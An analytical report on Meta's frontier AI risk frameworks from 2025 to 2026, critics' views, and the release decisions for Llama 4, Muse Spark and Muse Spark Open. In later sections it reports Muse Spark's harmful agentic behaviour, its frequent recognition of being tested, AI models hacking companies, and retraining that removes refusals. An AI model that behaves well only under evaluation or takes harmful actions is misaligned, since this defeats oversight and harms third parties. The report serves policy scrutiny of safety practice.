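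Meta also said it would weigh benefits as well as risks for every model below the critical level. That includes models at the high level, where the table forbids release. Meta did not say whether large benefits could override the ban.

The clause on moving a model from critical to high has a reasonable purpose, because a threat scenario covers only part of the path to a catastrophe, and a model may enable the scenario while another obstacle still prevents the catastrophe. But Meta would be revising its rules after a model had reached the critical level, with a commercial interest in the result, and it did not require anyone outside the company to approve the change. A model rated high still could not be released openly, so the clause mainly weakens the promise to stop development.

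### Critics of the thresholds

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development. The critical level applies only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could plan a narrower deployment or point to safeguards that would make the model safe enough but much less useful. He also thought the cybersecurity thresholds were very high and the described mitigations unpromising. He read Meta as mostly promising not to publish the weights of a dangerous model and to make any version it offered through an API reasonably resistant to misuse. He thought even that promise had loopholes, because Meta measured uplift against existing models.

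A commenter on his review was pleased that Meta had made a stronger commitment than expected, but questioned whether the high and critical levels really differ. An outcome can be "net new" because nobody can yet achieve it at a given cost. Suppose a model reduces the cost of making a weapon from $1 million to $800,000. Nobody could make it for $800,000 before, so the model uniquely enables the attack at that price. By this logic, almost any significant uplift would count as critical, and the high level would be empty.

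The objection is strongest if Meta defines the cost after seeing what the model can do. If Meta fixes the cost in advance at, say, $100,000, the same model gives uplift without enabling the scenario, and the high level has a use. Meta's cybersecurity scenarios set only a loose limit of this kind. All three refer to a cost "significantly less" than that of black-market services, but Meta gives no figure, so it could move the line between the two levels without changing the framework's text.

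In its critique *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours binding rules, found the word "uniquely" ambiguous. The group asked whether a model could still uniquely enable a scenario if another model, or a small team of human experts, could do the same. It also objected that a model had to possess all the enabling capabilities before Meta would examine it further. This objection to the initial screening is fair, since strong help with one difficult step could matter a great deal. Meta's definition of the high risk level does cover help with individual tasks, but a model that helps with only some tasks might never receive the detailed tests needed to place it at that level.

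The Center for AI Policy also criticised Meta for considering only deliberate misuse and ignoring catastrophes that AI agents might cause on their own. Some other developers had considered risks beyond misuse. According to METR, Google DeepMind's policy covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and several companies' policies covered the automation of AI research.

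### The 2025 grades and Llama 4

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index*. According to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, Meta received an F in the 2024 edition, before it had published the framework. In the summer 2025 edition, published in July, Meta received a D, with a score of 1.06 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and came fifth of seven companies.

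Meta received another D in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. It scored 1.10 and came sixth of eight companies. Its D+ for safety frameworks was one of its two best grades, and its score in that category was the fourth highest. The reviewers credited Meta with being the only company to use outcome-based thresholds, but thought it had set the trigger for mitigation "too high" and had not made clear who could halt development.

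These grades cover more than the framework, including lobbying, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling superhuman AI, for which Meta received an F. The reviewers' views on open release may also have influenced the grades. The index counted published weights in a company's favour as support for outside safety research, but two reviewers worried that releasing the weights of frontier models might do more harm than good.

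Meta had its first chance to show how it applied the framework in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 openly, two months after publishing its thresholds. In the model card, Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had not disclosed the methods or scope of these tests, or the level it had assigned to the model under the framework. Meta disclosed slightly more about cybersecurity, naming the abilities it had tested, such as automating attacks and exploiting software flaws, and saying that it had used threat modelling.

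Meta may have placed Llama 4 at the moderate level, the only level at which it allowed itself to release models, or it may have decided that Llama 4 was not advanced enough for the framework to apply. Readers of the model card could not tell which, nor could they check the result. Meta had not specifically promised to publish a model's level, but in Seoul it had promised public transparency about how it applied its thresholds, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Naming the level would hardly have helped an attacker. As with Llama 2, Meta said it had tested for weapons risks but gave the public no results to examine.

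## July 2025 to late 2026: looser thresholds, closed models and a return to open release

On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about AI that surpasses human abilities. He proposed giving everyone such a system to pursue their own goals, and said the benefits should reach people as broadly as possible. But he expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns, and wrote that Meta, which had called open sourcing AI "not optional" six months earlier, would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

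Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read Zuckerberg's letter as a possible sign that Meta would scale back its open releases. The letter contained no new rule. Meta had conceded in 2023 that some models should stay closed, and its February 2025 framework already barred it from publishing the weights of a high-risk model. Zuckerberg did not specify what capability or test result would lead Meta to hold back a model.

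### The April 2026 framework

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It lowered the level of danger at which it must act, but softened its description of what it would then do. Meta listed the main changes in a change log:

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | The model "uniquely enables" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute" to one | Tighter |
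| Critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Looser, mostly in wording |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control as well | Tighter |
| Frontier AI | Models that exceed the most advanced | Also models likely to exceed Meta's own in a risk area, or that take at least 10²⁶ operations to train | Tighter |
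| Reporting | No promise to publish ratings | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

A preparedness report is Meta's published account of a model's severe-risk tests, safeguards and release decision.

A model need only be "a material factor" in the harmful outcome to "substantially contribute" to it. If a group could build a weapon with either Meta's model or a rival's, Meta's model would not uniquely enable that outcome, but it could still be a material factor if the group chose to use it.

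Meta keeps the old test in one part of the critical level, which covers a model whose deployment could uniquely enable a threat scenario and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. A model also reaches that level if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta counts dangers that arise before full deployment, such as theft of the weights or use by its own staff.

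Both the 2025 and 2026 rules let Meta release a high-risk model once it has reduced the risk to moderate, so the change at the high level is smaller than the new label suggests. The loosening matters more at the critical level, where Meta had promised to stop development. It now promises tighter controls on the weights and may continue development if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The 2025 rules also allowed work to resume after successful mitigation, but Meta no longer presents stopping as the normal response.

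Under the wider definition, a model counts as frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any of the three risk areas, even if it trails the industry's best models. The 2025 framework left such models out.

Meta also limited the effect of its marginal-risk argument. An outcome now counts as "net new" if nobody can achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". A rival's release therefore cannot remove an outcome from the list. But the control group in an uplift study still has access to existing AI models, so the baseline can still rise as new models are released.

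Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta tests for two ways this could begin. A developer could lose the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, or the ability to monitor it in operation. Adding loss of control partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint that Meta had considered only deliberate misuse.

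Meta now sets numbers for some thresholds. In cybersecurity, testers start with simple hacking puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and delays deployment until harder tests are complete, which might include breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm. Meta also named the officials who decide, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, but still required no outside approval.

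### Testing a model before opening it

The framework covers both open and closed models, but Meta assumes a more capable adversary when it plans to publish the weights. For a closed model, it considers people who can only send prompts to try to trick the model into answering, but for an open one it must also consider people who can continue the model's training.

Meta has to measure the capabilities such people could reach. Testers train a copy of the model in the dangerous domain to estimate the most it could do there. They may also test a version that refuses no requests. These methods are an advance on the weapons tests of Llama 2, which Meta did not describe.

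The rules are vaguer about how well safeguards must survive retraining. Meta did not specify the minimum data or computing power the imagined adversary should have, or a score that a retrained model must stay below. Its biology example measures refusals instead. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of hazardous biology questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical attacks, so it could pass even if 60% of those attacks succeeded. Meta said it might require more where a deployment increases the risk, but set no figure for open release.

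*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can alter open models and disable external safeguards. If an open model still contains dangerous knowledge, safeguards may therefore barely reduce its risk.

### Muse Spark and the decision to keep it closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after it updated the framework, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that this was a break from the Llama models, although Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models.

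*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented Meta's risk assessment as part of the Muse Spark launch, but the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. The report rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that public access would materially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control risks moderate or lower.

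Meta then added safeguards and reduced the chemical and biological rating to moderate or lower. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored long-term behaviour for signs of a potential attacker. Muse Spark refused 98% of BioTIER requests, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta tested the deployed system, so the score does not show how the weights alone would behave on someone else's computer, where Meta could not monitor users.

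Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, gave this risk as the reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, and that several other risks were elevated. Meta's report supports his claim about biology but rates neither of the other two areas high. The two accounts may be compatible, since Wang was describing an earlier stage of training.

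Other tests found weaknesses that matter even without retraining. When an automated attacker adapted its prompts over several turns, Muse Spark broke Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4 (37.6%) or Claude Opus 4.6 (31.7%). On Agentic Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, it scored 47.7%, while the other two models scored zero. In the framework, Meta's example of an acceptable result was at most 50%.

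Apollo Research, an independent tester, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. A model that can do this could pass Meta's safety checks by behaving well only during tests. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta acknowledged that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

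Other outside results from 2026 have little bearing on open release. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark chose high-risk actions less often than other leading models across the 5,874 scenarios in PropensityBench. But retraining an open model can change how it tends to act. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluated the public summary of the model's training and gave the document section 72.22 for transparency and 47.73 for usefulness. Those scores cover disclosure about training, not safeguards against weapons.

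By July, Meta was concerned about cybersecurity as well as chemical and biological risks. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company could not rule out high risk in either area before safeguards, and again put the risk at moderate or lower afterwards. Meta offered this version to outside developers through an API, with features that let the model operate software tools.

### Zuckerberg's August essay

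On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg made a much broader case for wide access in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that safety depends on a balance of power, and that the greatest danger is a single company, government or AI system that nobody else can check. In his thought experiment, someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win even when in the wrong, but the courts would become fairer if everyone had one. Likewise, he wrote, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but people could use those skills to secure every system if everyone had them.

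This argument depends on defenders keeping up with attackers who have the same tools. That is plausible for much software, where a defender can find a flaw and patch it. In biology, a defender with an equally good model still has to develop, test and manufacture a treatment. Zuckerberg partly acknowledged the difference by calling for controls on the physical production of harmful materials and faster approval of new treatments.

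He urged humility about the likelihood of biological attacks, pointing out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. This is a fair point about motive, but the record comes from a period when such work required scarce expertise, which a capable model might supply. He also said the strategy should change if "harmful examples emerge", but that would be too late for weights Meta had already published.

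Most of the essay is an argument for giving people access to powerful AI, which Meta can do without publishing any weights. Zuckerberg said the most dangerous scenario was for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A free assistant in WhatsApp would also avoid that outcome, though Meta would still control it. His more specific reasons for openness were that it prevents centralisation, helps people secure widely used software, and keeps American models ahead of foreign ones.

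Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer the same day. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), the model has 30 billion parameters and runs on consumer hardware. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning that it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The company released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence without Llama 2's restrictions on large rivals. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk moderate or lower. The model is so much smaller than Muse Spark that it might not even meet the framework's definition of frontier AI, so its release gave little indication of how Meta would handle a more dangerous one.

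Meta also announced that it would release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta had commercial and political motives, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness would set it apart and give it a case for government support.

### The board and the critics

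Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was giving its "independent board of directors" the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. This is Meta's existing corporate board. The plan would still add a check, because under the April framework executives made release decisions and the board had only general oversight.

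Zuckerberg did not say whether the board would review a model before release or could block one, so the strength of this check is unclear. He also acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how far its directors can act against his wishes.

Zuckerberg told Axios that he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought Zuckerberg had his priorities wrong. In Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. The incidents are a serious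 problem for an argument that relies on people directing their own AI systems, whether the weights are open or closed.

Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that said it almost never agrees with Zuckerberg, supported him on open source but not on the rest of his vision. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access helps people protect systems such as voting infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed, even if it was fully open, and he wanted support for open models beyond the large companies. The essay is weak on this point, because a world where billions of people depend on one company's models is still fairly centralised.

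The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* describes a September interview in which Zuckerberg criticised labs that train more advanced models without releasing them. He also said that some of Meta's own work was closed, and he did not promise to open everything.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, nearly 12 times the size of the largest Llama 2 model. Muse Spark Open appears to be the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta had promised in August.

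This open release is a much harder test of Meta's 2023 position than Llama 2 was. Meta had twice been unable to rule out high chemical and biological risk, before safeguards, in the same model family, and Wang had cited that risk when explaining why the original model stayed closed. Meta therefore needed to show what had changed in six months.

The announcement contains five sentences on safety. Meta said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights bring their own considerations. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", nearly the same words it had used in April about the closed Muse Spark. It also said the model met the thresholds for release under its framework, which it had renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results, but the announcement itself gives no risk rating before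 or after safeguards and no result from a retrained copy.

If Meta kept the April rules, it could have approved the model on either of two grounds. It may have found that even a copy trained to be as dangerous as possible stayed at moderate risk. That would be surprising in a successor to Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 unless Meta had removed dangerous knowledge from the model, which Meta didn't mention in the announcement. Or it may have rated the model high risk and judged that the extra safety training had reduced the risk enough, in which case that training would have to withstand an adversary's retraining.

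Meta encouraged developers to customise Muse Spark Open by training it further, which is also the basic method for removing refusals. The model's size offers some protection, since two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it but retraining it takes much more computing power. But one person with enough computing power could share an uncensored copy with everyone else, as happened with Llama 2.

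Meta could also argue that the release adds little marginal risk. In April it had compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on obstacles that would-be attackers face. One open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. An attacker could already get much of the same help from an open model. However, these figures are for the original Muse Spark. Meta would need to repeat the comparison for the later version, using copies that testers had trained in the dangerous domains.

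The April framework requires Meta to update a preparedness report promptly when a move from closed to open release materially changes its earlier risk assessment. On the day it published the weights, Meta said a full evaluation report would be "available soon", so people could download the model before they could read that report.
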